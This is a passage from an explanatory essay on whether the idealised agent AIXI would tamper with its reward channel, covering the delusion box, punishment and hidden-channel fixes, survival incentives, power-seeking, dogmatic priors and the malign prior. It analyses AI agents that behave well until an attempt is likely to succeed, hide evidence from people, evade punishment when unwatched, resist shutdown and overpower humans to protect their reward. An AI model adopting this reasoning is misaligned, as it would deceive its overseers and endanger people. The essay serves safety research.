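Cohen does not think every advanced agent must plan as the second assumption describes. He has designed one that does not, by making it pessimistic about anything new. For ordinary AI systems, critics can also dispute the first assumption, for example by doubting that trained networks pursue reward. Neither exception applies to AIXI. It is still uncertain how strongly AIXI's prior favours the distal hypothesis, how much reward it would lose by running a test, and how far ahead it plans. Attempts to repair the training have to change one of these.

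### More training and better examples

More training of the same kind doesn't change the odds. If AIXI's last cycle is fixed in advance, training does use up steps, so the information is worth only 6 units when 100 steps remain and 0.6 when 10 remain. With 10 steps left, the test is no longer worthwhile, but people get only 10 more steps of work from AIXI. AIXI would also prefer to test early, when it has more time to use the answer.

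Making the good deeds more varied does not help, for the same reason. After each one, the camera still reads the number that the box shows. A better measure of goodness cannot help either, because the box already measures it perfectly. Cohen dislikes the common term "specification gaming" for this kind of failure because it suggests that a more careful choice of reward would prevent it. Any reward has to reach the agent through some physical process, which the agent may be able to interfere with.

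One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested that the engineers could train the agent by holding up the paper themselves a few times and telling it that these readings do not count. Cohen imagined doing this with a button that marks a reward as false. The distal hypothesis would not change, but the proximal one would become longer: the reward equals the number the camera records, unless someone is pressing the button.

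AIXI receives a reward in every cycle, so the engineers would have to send it one while the button is down. If they typed in the true number from the box, that would refute the plain camera hypothesis but not a longer version, in which the reward comes from the keyboard when someone presses the button and from the camera otherwise.

Each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its weight. If the exception adds 5 bits, the probability of the proximal hypothesis falls from 0.3 to about 0.013, and the information is still worth 2.6 units, more than AIXI loses by running the test. If the exception adds 10 bits, the information is worth less than 0.1 units, and AIXI leaves the camera alone.

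So this repair could work. Cohen thought that engineers might be able to add enough such complications to make the agent ignore the proximal hypothesis, and said he would like people to look into it. But AIXI may not need the exception. If its programs already model the room, including the keyboard and the cable, then "the reward equals the number on the wire" covers both the camera and the keyboard. The demonstrations never contradict this hypothesis, because the engineers send their corrections down the same wire.

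### Punishing interference

People could also punish AIXI whenever it reaches for the paper. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic called Rob and an invented defender of AIXI called Xia, Xia similarly proposes using rewards and punishments to keep AIXI away from cliffs, volcanoes and anything else that might destroy it. Rob answers that AIXI will notice people's hands moving towards the punishment button just before each punishment, predict that the punishments will stop when the hands are gone, and try the cliff edge when nobody is there.

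The same reasoning applies to the camera. Every punishment so far took place with someone near the button, so interference may always bring punishment, or may do so only when someone is present. More such punishments do not change the odds between these two hypotheses, just as more good deeds did not change the odds between the box and the camera.

Suppose AIXI gives these two hypotheses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and now knows it can gain reward by controlling the camera. An attempt with nobody around would gain 200 units if the second hypothesis is true, so the expected gain is 60 units. The punishment AIXI expects if the first hypothesis is true must exceed 60 / 0.7, or about 86 units, to deter the attempt. If people punish AIXI by withholding its usual reward of 0.8 units a step, it must expect about 107 steps without reward.

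Xia suggests teaching AIXI to fear a very large punishment by giving it a series of growing ones. Rob replies that the feared punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and that fear of it might then dominate everything AIXI does. The plan also depends on AIXI, which is extremely good at prediction, expecting a punishment that would not come. Another obstacle is that every punishment in AIXI's experience has ended, because people can't show it an endless one and then go on using it.

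Rob also points out that AIXI learns to predict what its programmers will notice, not what is dangerous. If a form of interference is so strange that they would miss it, AIXI has no reason to expect punishment for it.

Punishment has a further drawback in the case of the box. If the box displays 0.8 and the people with the button send a 0, the mismatch is evidence that reward depends on what they send rather than on what the box displays. AIXI would otherwise have had to run its own test to get this evidence.

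Punishment works as long as AIXI expects people to be watching and cannot stop them from pressing the button. An automatic alarm would cover nights and weekends, but its signal also has to reach the agent, so the alarm is another device for AIXI to learn about.

### Hiding or protecting the channel

AIXI's prior already contains programs that describe the camera, cable or key press that delivers its reward, and engineers cannot remove them. To try to keep AIXI from finding out how its reward reaches it, engineers can make those programs long compared with competing programs and make them hard to test.

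This works best in a very simple setting. In Cohen's example, an agent only sees chess positions and only moves pieces. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess is short, while the alternative has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess games, and a reward that depends on what the computer records. The agent would have little reason to take the alternative seriously, and it is hard to see how moving pieces could test it.

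An agent that does useful work in the wider world has to understand cameras and computers anyway. Once its programs model them, specifying that the reward comes from one of them takes only a few more bits. This applies to Hutter's humanoid robot, with its camera, microphone and teacher in the same room. Hiding the reward channel from the robot would mean hiding much of what it needs for its job.

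Tamper-proof wiring makes the test harder to carry out but doesn't change AIXI's hypotheses. In the example, AIXI would give up as much as 60 units of reward for the information, or as much as 600 with 10,000 steps remaining. When an interviewer raised the idea of such wiring, Cohen answered that interference was already hard in his model, since the agent would have to defeat any people who tried to stop it. Good engineering protects against an agent with a short horizon or few abilities, but it has to improve as the horizon or the abilities grow.

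### A prior that favours the box

If AIXI initially considered the proximal hypothesis unlikely enough, it would never run the test. With 1,000 steps remaining, this happens if the distal programs have an advantage of only 8 bits, which makes them 256 times as likely as the proximal ones. With a million steps, it takes 18 bits, since each doubling of the horizon adds roughly one bit. By comparison, odds of 0.7 to 0.3 give an advantage of little more than 1 bit.

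These are small numbers for a program that describes a world. It is hard to give the advantage to the right programs, because the universal prior depends only on length and programs are not labelled by whether their rewards follow the state of the world or a number in a cable. *The Problem with AIXI* discusses a similar difficulty. In it, Xia proposes deleting every program in which rewards continue after the agent's body is destroyed. Rob replies that it would be easy to delete programs that give high rewards after a certain clock tick, but that AIXI offers no way to specify which patterns of pixels mean that the agent is about to die.

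Even if someone managed this, AIXI might still come across a difference between the box and the camera, though it would have no reason to look for one. A single mismatch would eliminate the simple distal programs, however much weight they had. The proximal programs would then have most of the weight, unless the prior also favoured other distal programs that could explain the mismatch. Removing the proximal programs would prevent this, but the resulting agent would not be AIXI, which considers every computable environment, and it would be unable to learn a true fact about its own situation.

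Even if AIXI keeps believing the distal hypothesis, its behaviour is only as good as whatever it believes the reward follows. With the magic box, reward follows the state of the world, so the outcome is good by construction, though Cohen notes that the agent might still seek power to make sure things went well. In practice there is no such box. If a person types in how satisfied they are, the distal hypothesis is that reward follows their satisfaction. Cohen thinks this might restrain the agent, since the person may not be satisfied with an agent that takes over the world. But AIXI could also make the person easier to satisfy, the flaw Hibbard eventually acknowledged in his own plan.

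### Reward as a message

Someone could accept all of this and still think that it misunderstands what reward is for. A teacher who rewards a pupil for a correct sum is telling the pupil to do sums like that one, and a pupil who responds by learning to forge the teacher's ticks has not understood. On this view, an agent that ignores what its rewards mean is solving the wrong problem, and we can learn little from its skill about how an intelligent learner would behave.

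The usual theory of reinforcement learning does leave out the message, as the objection says. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) openly assumes that, once there is a sequence of rewards, an agent that maximises them will act as its designer intended, and it leaves the cases where this is false to a separate field of research. One problem it raises is that the people giving the rewards may not notice that the agent broke something or cheated on the way to a good result. The assumption fails even with the magic box, which would detect this.

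But AIXI is the kind of learner that the objection describes. Its formula adds up the rewards and has no term for what a teacher meant by them. Rob similarly argues that AIXItl is solving the wrong problem, because it only models which of its outputs will make people press the reward button. The objection may therefore be a good reason not to build anything like AIXI, but it does not help people who hope to make AIXI behave well by rewarding it.

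AIXI may understand the message, but it uses that understanding, like everything else it knows about people, only to predict reward. A different learner could treat each reward as evidence about a goal it never observes directly, as the machines in "assistance games" treat people's behaviour. It could then see a 1 on the sheet of paper, conclude that the reading was false, and go on believing that the box is what matters. AIXI can't draw this conclusion, because it maximises the number itself rather than treating it as evidence about a goal. Its teachers can choose which numbers to send, but no sequence of numbers will change the formula that tells AIXI to maximise them.

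## What AIXI does once it can control its reward

Suppose AIXI has learned that its reward arrives as a physical signal, and has found a way to set that signal itself. Getting reward by interfering with the reward channel instead of doing the task is called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s that let rats stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains. It is fairly easy to show that AIXI would wirehead, but whether it would harm anyone depends on what it would do afterwards, which is much harder to determine.

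### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave an AIXI-like agent a "delusion box", a device that can rewrite the agent's own inputs.

The environment has two parts, an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment contains everything the designers care about, such as the task, the room and the people in it. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent, and every observation and reward passes through it. In each cycle, the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a small program to the box, which runs the program on the next observation and reward. At first the program changes nothing.

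For example, a cleaning robot's floor is still dirty, and the inner environment sends out a picture of the floor and a reward of 0.2. If the robot has given the box the program "replace the reward with 1", it receives the same picture but a reward of 1.

Nobody tells the agent that the box exists, or that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to find out. They also assume the inner environment cannot read the program, so the people there can't inspect it to catch the agent.

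The delusion box represents any real shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. The sheet of paper in front of the camera in Cohen's example was a crude delusion box.

### When a reward maximiser uses the box

Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to a delusion box existing, and let *r̄* be the average reward per cycle it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

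If the agent tries to set its reward to 1, it gets 1 per cycle if the box exists and at least 0 if it does not. Trying is therefore worth at least *P*. If it does not try, it gets *r̄* if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so not trying is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*). Trying is certainly better once

$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

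| Expected reward without the box | The agent uses the box no later than when *P* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 |

Giving the agent higher rewards for honest work raises the threshold, but it reaches 1 only if the agent gets a perfect reward in every cycle. If people gave the agent a perfect reward whatever it did, they could no longer steer it.

These thresholds are upper limits because they are based on assumptions that favour honest work, namely that if there is no box, honest work earns a perfect reward and a failed attempt earns nothing ever again. If honest work instead earns *r̄* whether or not the box exists, the threshold falls to *r̄*, which is 0.8 in the last row. If the agent also loses only one cycle's reward out of 1,000 after a failed attempt and then goes back to work, the threshold in that row is about 0.004.

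In other respects the calculation favours the box, because it assumes that the box works at once, keeps working for as long as the agent counts rewards, and brings no punishment. It also leaves out how *P* gets so high. Ring and Orseau assume that it does, whereas Cohen and his co-authors explain why ordinary training would not stop AIXI from finding out.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, presents the same choice in a small grid world. One tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later reward reads about 10^16, far more than the agent could earn by following the rules. The grid contains nobody who might object, so the demonstration illustrates only the decision to wirehead, not what might happen afterwards.

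### Four agents with the same box

Ring and Orseau offered the box to four agents that learn and plan alike but score their histories differently.

| Agent | What earns a high score | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal achieved | Fakes those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Makes its input predictable |
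| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not keep using it |

The goal-seeking agent scores only once, when its observations meet the goal, and each cycle of delay halves the score. Suppose the goal is for its camera to show a finished bridge. Building the bridge takes 10 cycles, so it scores at most 1/1,024. The box could produce convincing pictures in 3 cycles, which would score 1/8 if the box exists. The agent therefore cheats if it thinks the chance that the box exists is more than 1 in 128. Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't help here, because the agent judges the goal by what it sees.

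The prediction-seeking agent has an even simpler trick, which is to use the box to keep the screen permanently black. It then avoids all the wrong predictions it would make in a complicated world.

Both of these agents must replace the pictures from the inner environment with invented ones, which leaves them blind. The reward-seeking agent changes only one number and can still see everything else. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, it keeps its ability to reason and take in information. This weakens Hutter's comparison with hard drugs, since an AIXI that sets its reward to 1 can still watch its battery.

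The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing lasting from the box, because it can't learn anything from a message it wrote itself. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that knowledge may be the only non-trivial objective that an agent can't fake in this way. But the 2011 version of the agent was designed for worlds without randomness and could mistake noise for information, so it might stare at an untuned television forever. Orseau conceded that one could call this self-delusion too, and was working on a version without the fault.

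Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They meant that it investigates the real world, as its designers intended. That is not enough to make it Friendly, because its score, like AIXI's, doesn't depend on anyone's welfare.

### What changes when the agent can die

So far, using the box carries no risk for the agents. Ring and Orseau next placed the agent's own program in the inner environment, where other things can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs whatever program is there. They say an agent dies when something replaces its program with one that no longer pursues its objective.

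They compared the four agents with a fifth, the survival agent, which scores 1 in each cycle when its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. This agent becomes timid. If it believes an action will delete its program for one cycle, it may never try that action again, and so never find out that the action has become safe.

Their main result concerns a special case in which the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the survival agent:

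- Only two programs can ever run. One is the agent's original program, and the other is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0.
- The agent receives full information about the inner environment, including the true reward, alongside the reward it has altered.
- It already knows how its environment works, and it looks as far ahead as the survival agent does.

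The original program sets the reward to 1 for as long as it is running, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton has taken over. The agent's total reward is therefore the number of cycles it survives. This is also the survival agent's score, so the two agents rank every plan in the same order.

A cleaning robot that could control its own reward would still recharge its battery, but it would clean the floor only if a dirty floor might lead someone to replace its program.

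The argument depends heavily on the replacement being a simpleton. If the replacement were a program that left the box at 1, the rewards would keep coming after the original program had gone, and the agent's formula would include all of them. The agent would then have no reason to resist being replaced.

Ring and Orseau nevertheless think that, beyond this special case, reward-seeking agents in the real world could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". Their arguments cover only an agent that already knows its environment, but they say it is reasonable to assume that a learning agent would eventually behave the same way. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems, though they give proofs where they can.

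The other agents also want to stay alive, but this conflicts more with their other aims. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which it can use the box for long enough. Ring and Orseau suggest it could find one by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has to choose between watching for danger, which brings surprises, and watching a black screen, which is easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent needs to survive to learn, but survival alone does not satisfy it.

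### Would it go idle, leave or stand guard?

Readers of Orseau's interview argued about what AIXI would do after seizing its reward button. It might press the button until its power ran out, build a spaceship and press the button somewhere sunny and quiet, or kill everyone so that nobody could switch it off.

Orseau thought that once people can no longer threaten the agent or force it to do things their way, it can pursue its objective without considering them and will treat them only as tools. People would then have no power over the agent, but it would not follow that the agent had any use for them or any reason to harm them.

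One argument that AIXI would stay idle is that every plan that keeps the button pressed brings the same reward. If AIXI is certain to get a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle whatever it does, all its actions have the same value and it has no reason to conquer anything. But it also has no reason to sit still, and since Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by alphabetical order, an agent with nothing to gain might do something arbitrary.

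But exact ties should be rare. AIXI never rules out a program that fits its history, and some of those programs always predict that the reward signal will fail tomorrow, so it can never be certain of its reward. This uncertainty alone does not make it seek power, because some of these programs predict that the signal will fail unless AIXI does something unrelated to power, such as waving its left arm. It would gather batteries and spare parts only if its experience suggested that they help keep the signal working, as experience of ordinary machines does.

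Another argument is that AIXI has no concept of itself as a physical thing, so it would not connect losing its power supply with its own end. Orseau said in MIRI's interview that an agent of this type can still predict that it may be "killed" in a limited sense. It can predict that an anvil about to fall on its body will destroy its sensors and that no more rewards will reach it. This works as long as the agent treats everything except its "brain" as part of the environment. A flat battery that cuts off the reward signal is the same kind of event, so AIXI would try to prevent it even without a concept of death.

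Hutter later favoured the view that the agent would guard its reward signal. In his 2024 talk *ASI Safety via AIXI*, he conjectured that an unconstrained superintelligence would keep preserving itself after wireheading, including by acquiring power over resources, and he invited PhD students to prove or disprove this. He had once argued that concern for the long term would keep AIXI from hacking its signal, but once AIXI has hacked it, the same concern is a reason to protect it.

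A commentator on the talk conjectured, more hopefully, that the agent might simplify its reward mechanism until reward required no thought and almost no resources, which would amount to suicide in permanent bliss. People would then get useful work from the agent until it was strong enough to tamper with its reward, at which point it would become inactive.

In Ring and Orseau's model, this agent would replace itself with the program that leaves the box at 1. It loses nothing by doing this if the box is safe. But that simple program cannot notice a flood or a technician about to tamper with the box, so an agent that sees any remaining danger does better by not replacing itself. The outcome is harmless only if nothing can threaten the signal or the agent can do nothing to protect it.

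### The value of removing a small risk

Suppose AIXI has set its reward to 1 and adds up its reward over the next 1,000 cycles. In each cycle, there is a small chance that it permanently loses the reward signal.

| Chance of losing the signal per cycle | Expected total reward | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 632 | |
| 1 in 10,000 | 952 | 320 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 995 | 43 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999.5 | 4.5 |

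Each improvement to AIXI's defences is worth less than the one before, but still worth something. A person would eventually find something better to do, but AIXI's reward is already at the maximum and no other activity can add to it. It will therefore keep improving its defences as long as doing so doesn't put the reward signal at greater risk.

How far the agent might go to protect its reward signal depends on what threatens the signal. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why in more detail. The operators may notice the tampering and switch the computer off. Even if they don't, the computer needs electricity and replacement parts, which depend on a large part of the human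 economy.

Bengio and colleagues compare the agent to a bear cub whose trainer rewards it with fish for doing tricks. Once the cub has grown into an adult grizzly, it can take the fish and has no reason to do the tricks. The comparison explains the tampering better than the takeover, because a bear that takes a fish does not usually go on to secure its future supply. Whether the agent attempts a takeover depends on how far ahead it plans.

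They also expect such an agent to wait until it has a better chance of seizing its reward signal. Suppose AIXI earns 0.8 per cycle for honest work and has 1,000 cycles left. Seizing the signal would raise its reward to 1 per cycle, but a failed attempt would end all reward. An attempt now has a 50% chance of success, so its expected reward is 500, less than the 800 from honest work. If AIXI works for 100 cycles first and the chance rises to 90%, the expected reward is 80 + 0.9 × 900 = 890. AIXI therefore behaves well for 100 cycles and then makes its attempt. During those cycles it would also hide anything that might make people more careful.

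AIXI eventually stops waiting because it has a limited number of cycles left, and a longer delay leaves fewer of them at the higher reward. An agent with endless time could always put the attempt off, and Hutter noted in 2012 that immortality can cause laziness. Even for such an agent, a threat to the reward signal would create something like a deadline.

### How people come to harm

Wireheading does not in itself hurt anyone. If a cleaning robot sets its own reward to 1, runs on its own solar panel and has owners who don't mind, the owners lose only a cleaner, which they can replace. The agent in Ring and Orseau's simplest model is also harmless. It is immortal and its box is perfectly safe, so it has no reason to interfere with anybody.

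Once AIXI controls its reward signal, it would harm people to protect that signal only if three conditions held. People must either threaten the signal or have something that would make it safer. AIXI must be able to act against them, and it must expect doing so to bring more reward than hiding, leaving or making a deal.

The table roughly shows how much danger AIXI would accept. Suppose people cause most of the risk, and overpowering them would cut it from 1 in 1,000 per cycle to 1 in 10,000. Success would raise AIXI's expected reward from 632 to 952, so the attempt is worthwhile even with a 33% chance of failing and ending all reward. If the risk is already 1 in 100,000 and overpowering people would cut it to 1 in a million, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 0.5%. So AIXI has most to gain from a fight when people are likely to switch it off and can still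 be beaten, and once they pose almost no threat, it would fight only if almost certain to win.

AIXI would leave in a spaceship if that kept its reward signal just as secure with less danger. It would still need metal and fuel, which people might also want. An agent that can always use a little more energy to protect its reward signal may end up competing for resources with people who have never threatened it.

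Cohen and colleagues write that if some policy would let AIXI take over the world and give itself the maximum reward, AIXI would find that policy and carry it out. They expect AIXI to neutralise every intelligent threat to stay in control. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Conversation that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

The reasoning holds if such a policy exists, if AIXI knows enough to find it, and if no safer plan yields as much reward. AIXI's definition guarantees none of these conditions, so *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* separately assumes that lasting control is probably achievable and that the more capable side probably wins. These assumptions seem likely to me to hold more often than not for a powerful AIXI in a world full of people who want to regain control of it, though nobody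 has proved this.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) supports the same conclusion for a wider class of agents. It proves that, under certain conditions in a standard simplified model of decision-making, the best policy for most reward functions is to keep options open. This applies in particular when the agent can be shut down. For example, an agent might be able to end up in any of five states, one of which is being switched off. If rewards are assigned to the states at random, being switched off is the best state only one time in five, so the agent usually does better by avoiding it.

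The result describes what is typical across many reward functions and does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. For a wireheading AIXI, we know the reward function. The agent gets 1 while the signal lasts and 0 afterwards, so shutdown is its worst outcome, whatever most other agents would prefer. This preference would reverse if rewards could be negative, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found in their study of how shifting the reward changes an agent's attitude to its own death.

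### Could an agent seek power out of curiosity?

In all of these arguments, AIXI seeks power because power protects its reward. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that an agent like AIXI might also seek power out of curiosity.

Self-AIXI is a variant of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour instead of searching through every possible plan. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies and gives more weight to those that have predicted its past actions well. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will later act as the mixture predicts. Given enough experience and suitable conditions, it does as well as AIXI.

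Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. An agent in a corridor with eight doors to eight different rooms can bring about eight distinguishable futures, so it has 3 bits of empowerment. In a locked cell where every action has the same result, it has 0 bits.

Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI that measures how far its predicted policy, *ζ*, is from AIXI's policy, *π*\*. The original Self-AIXI has no such term. They then show that, in simplified notation,

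$$\text{variational empowerment} = \text{empowerment} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \zeta)$$

Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is zero when they are identical. As Self-AIXI learns to act like AIXI, the difference shrinks to zero and the estimate rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that AIXI maximises empowerment, and that power-seeking can come directly from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open. The blog post *Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment*, which explains the paper of the same name, gives the example of an AI devoted purely to science that tries to secure more laboratory equipment and computing power.

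The result holds only under strong conditions: the true environment must be among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent must have unlimited computing power and memory and be able to approximate its own empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi ran no experiments and call their results primarily conceptual.

The conclusion also seems to go further than the equation supports. When the difference shrinks to zero, the estimate rises to match the agent's actual empowerment, but the actual empowerment need not increase. For example, if the actual empowerment is 3 bits and the difference falls from 1 to 0, the estimate rises from 2 to 3, but the agent is still in a corridor with eight doors, and nothing in the equation makes it look for one with sixteen.

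AIXI itself might choose the cell. If the cell gives a reward of 1 in every cycle up to AIXI's horizon and the corridor never leads to a reward above 0.9, AIXI enters the cell and gives up all 3 bits.

An agent with a real bonus for empowerment would behave differently from AIXI, especially after wireheading. Hayashi and Takahashi describe a choice between two regions that offer the same immediate reward, one of which gives the agent more control. An agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, while one that also values empowerment picks the region with more control. A wireheading agent gets the same reward everywhere, so even a small bonus could send it looking for more control when its signal was already perfectly safe. AIXI has no such bonus, so it would have no preference between the cell and the corridor if both gave a reward of 1 and were equally safe.

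## How the prior and the reward range change AIXI's conduct

AIXI's designer must first choose a universal computer, which fixes the prior, and a range for the rewards. The choice of computer can completely change what AIXI does, and so can the position of zero in the reward range. For pure prediction, the choice of computer hardly matters, because a different one changes the total number of errors only by a constant.

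### A prior that makes AIXI obey

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that for any computable policy, however foolish, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it as long as the policy keeps earning a little reward. They call such a prior dogmatic. It makes AIXI expect that deviating from the policy will probably lead to hell, a state in which every later reward is 0.

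To build such a prior, the designer takes an ordinary universal prior and adds a "hell hypothesis", a world that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while AIXI follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once AIXI deviates from it. The hell hypothesis gets a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior gets *ε*/2, where *ε* is a small number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the result counts as a universal prior.

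Suppose the policy is to tap one key all day, which earns 0.3 per cycle, and *ε* is 0.05. Once the weights add up to 1, the hell hypothesis has a probability of 1/1.05, or about 0.952:

| | Hell hypothesis (0.952) | Ordinary prior (0.048) | Expected reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap the key | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Do anything else | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.048 |

AIXI taps the key. Tapping never tests the threat, because both hypotheses predict the same percepts for an agent that obeys. The odds between them therefore stay where the designer set them, just as a record of good deeds did not change the odds between the box and the camera. AIXI stops tapping only when it expects tapping to earn less than about 0.05 per cycle, because it then has little reward to lose.

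The threat of hell also works only if AIXI counts rewards beyond the next one. Leike and Hutter note that an AIXI that counts only the next reward can't be deterred this way, so it does learn to predict sequences well.

Another of their priors makes AIXI indifferent between all actions. Every program on the computer that defines this prior starts with a string of random bits as long as AIXI's lifetime, and the computer uses these bits to scramble AIXI's actions before the rest of the program receives them. If AIXI chooses between 0 and 1, half the weight goes to programs that receive its choice and half to programs that receive the opposite. The predicted reward is therefore the same whichever it chooses, so every policy is optimal.

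These computers are hard to dismiss, although Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. The dogmatic one can run any ordinary program with only 5 extra bits when *ε* is 0.05, and nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural universal computer. One could require short translations to and from some reference computer, but somebody would still have to choose the reference.

These results also weaken the sense in which AIXI is optimal. Under a suitable prior, a policy of doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has it. If a rival does better than a given policy in one environment, another computable environment gives that policy maximum reward, and the rival none, from the point where their actions first differ.

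### Could a designer use it to fix good conduct?

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a good policy as easily as a silly one. But the designer would have to write the good policy as a program that gives an action for every possible history, and could then run that program without AIXI. Using AIXI would add only the risk that it stops following the policy when rewards become scarce.

It would be more useful to forbid certain actions and leave AIXI free to choose among the rest. The hell hypothesis would then punish only forbidden actions, and the arithmetic would stay the same. This has an advantage over punishment by people, which AIXI might escape, because the threat is part of AIXI's own prior. Even permanent control of the reward channel would be worth at most 0.048 per cycle if the rule forbade the action that led to it.

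The rule is hard to write because it has to be a program that reads AIXI's motor commands, camera images and rewards. "Never send command 7" is easy to write, but "Never hurt anyone" requires a program that can tell from the images which commands are about to hurt someone. This is harder than building Hibbard's recogniser, which only had to judge how people already felt. AIXI would also take any harmful action that the rule missed if doing so raised its expected reward.

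For AIXI to keep obeying, it must also keep giving weight to the hell hypothesis. A designer can use 20 bits to lower the break-out point to one in a million, so that AIXI would obey even when it expects very small rewards. But if AIXI ever breaks the rule and then receives a single nonzero reward, it permanently rules out the hell hypothesis. A long power cut that left it expecting almost no further reward might be enough to make it break the rule.

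*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, extends the construction to other sets of environments, so the method is not specific to AIXI. Each environment gets a twin that behaves identically towards an obedient agent but sends a disobedient one to hell, and the prior puts most of its weight on the twins.

Yudkowsky's definition of Friendliness rules out safeguards that depend on the AI believing something false, because they should fail as the AI improves. The threat of hell is an awkward case because it is false, yet AIXI, which already reasons perfectly, never collects the evidence against it. An agent that explored more would discover that the threat is false.

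### Exploration and traps

Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's dependence on its prior to a lack of exploration. Three agents that explore more, the Thompson sampling agent, BayesExp and Inq, are "asymptotically optimal", which means roughly that in any computable environment they eventually do as well as possible from the situation they have reached. The first two do so only on average over time. An agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet this standard by doing as well as the trap allows.

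Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that asymptotically optimal agents are eventually destroyed or incapacitated if the real environment offers no way to get near-perfect rewards forever. Under that assumption, an agent that is sure to do well in every computable environment must keep trying every computable course of action for as long as it can.

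To see why, suppose an agent jumps off a roof ten times and then never again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one up to that point, but gives perfect rewards forever after an eleventh jump. The agent can't tell the two apart from what it has seen. If it never jumps again, it misses those rewards in the second environment, which breaks its guarantee. It therefore has to jump an eleventh time, and the same argument then applies to the twelfth.

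If each jump off a roof has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 jumps and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid eventual destruction only by losing access to roofs and everything else that could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, since an agent in the real world that cannot destroy itself can do very little.

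The theorem covers any event, not just the agent's destruction. If the agent has opportunities to poison a city's water, each with at least some fixed chance of success, it will eventually either poison the water or run out of them. Adding exploration to overcome a bad prior could therefore harm people much more than the bad prior would.

AIXI explores only while it expects to gain from it, and Cohen and colleagues use a simplified version of AIXI to show how soon it can stop. One of the three researchers behaved similarly as a child. He wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough but never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something.

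In their example, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it always gives 0. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. At the start, there is a 25% chance that action 1 already gives 1, so trying it once is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59 per step, against 0.5 for always taking action 0. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give 1 is only 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries action 1 again, even if that action starts to give 1 at step 150.

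Cohen and colleagues find AIXI's caution reasonable, given what exploration does to the other agents. But this caution protects AIXI's reward, not bystanders, which is one reason to let a trusted mentor explore instead.

### Could programs in the prior manipulate AIXI?

A designer has to add the hell hypothesis on purpose. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may already contain hypotheses that would manipulate whoever uses it. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list this among the problems that have received comparatively little attention, and call the argument "somewhat intricate". It goes roughly like this:

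1. A very short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. The program might print the state of one particular cell at regular intervals.
2. If the simulation runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in it and spread.
3. They may work out that somebody in another universe could be using the universal prior to make important decisions, and want to influence those decisions.
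4. They arrange for the part of their universe that the program prints to match what an agent such as AIXI has seen so far. AIXI therefore has no reason to eliminate the program.
5. At an important moment, they change the output to suit themselves.

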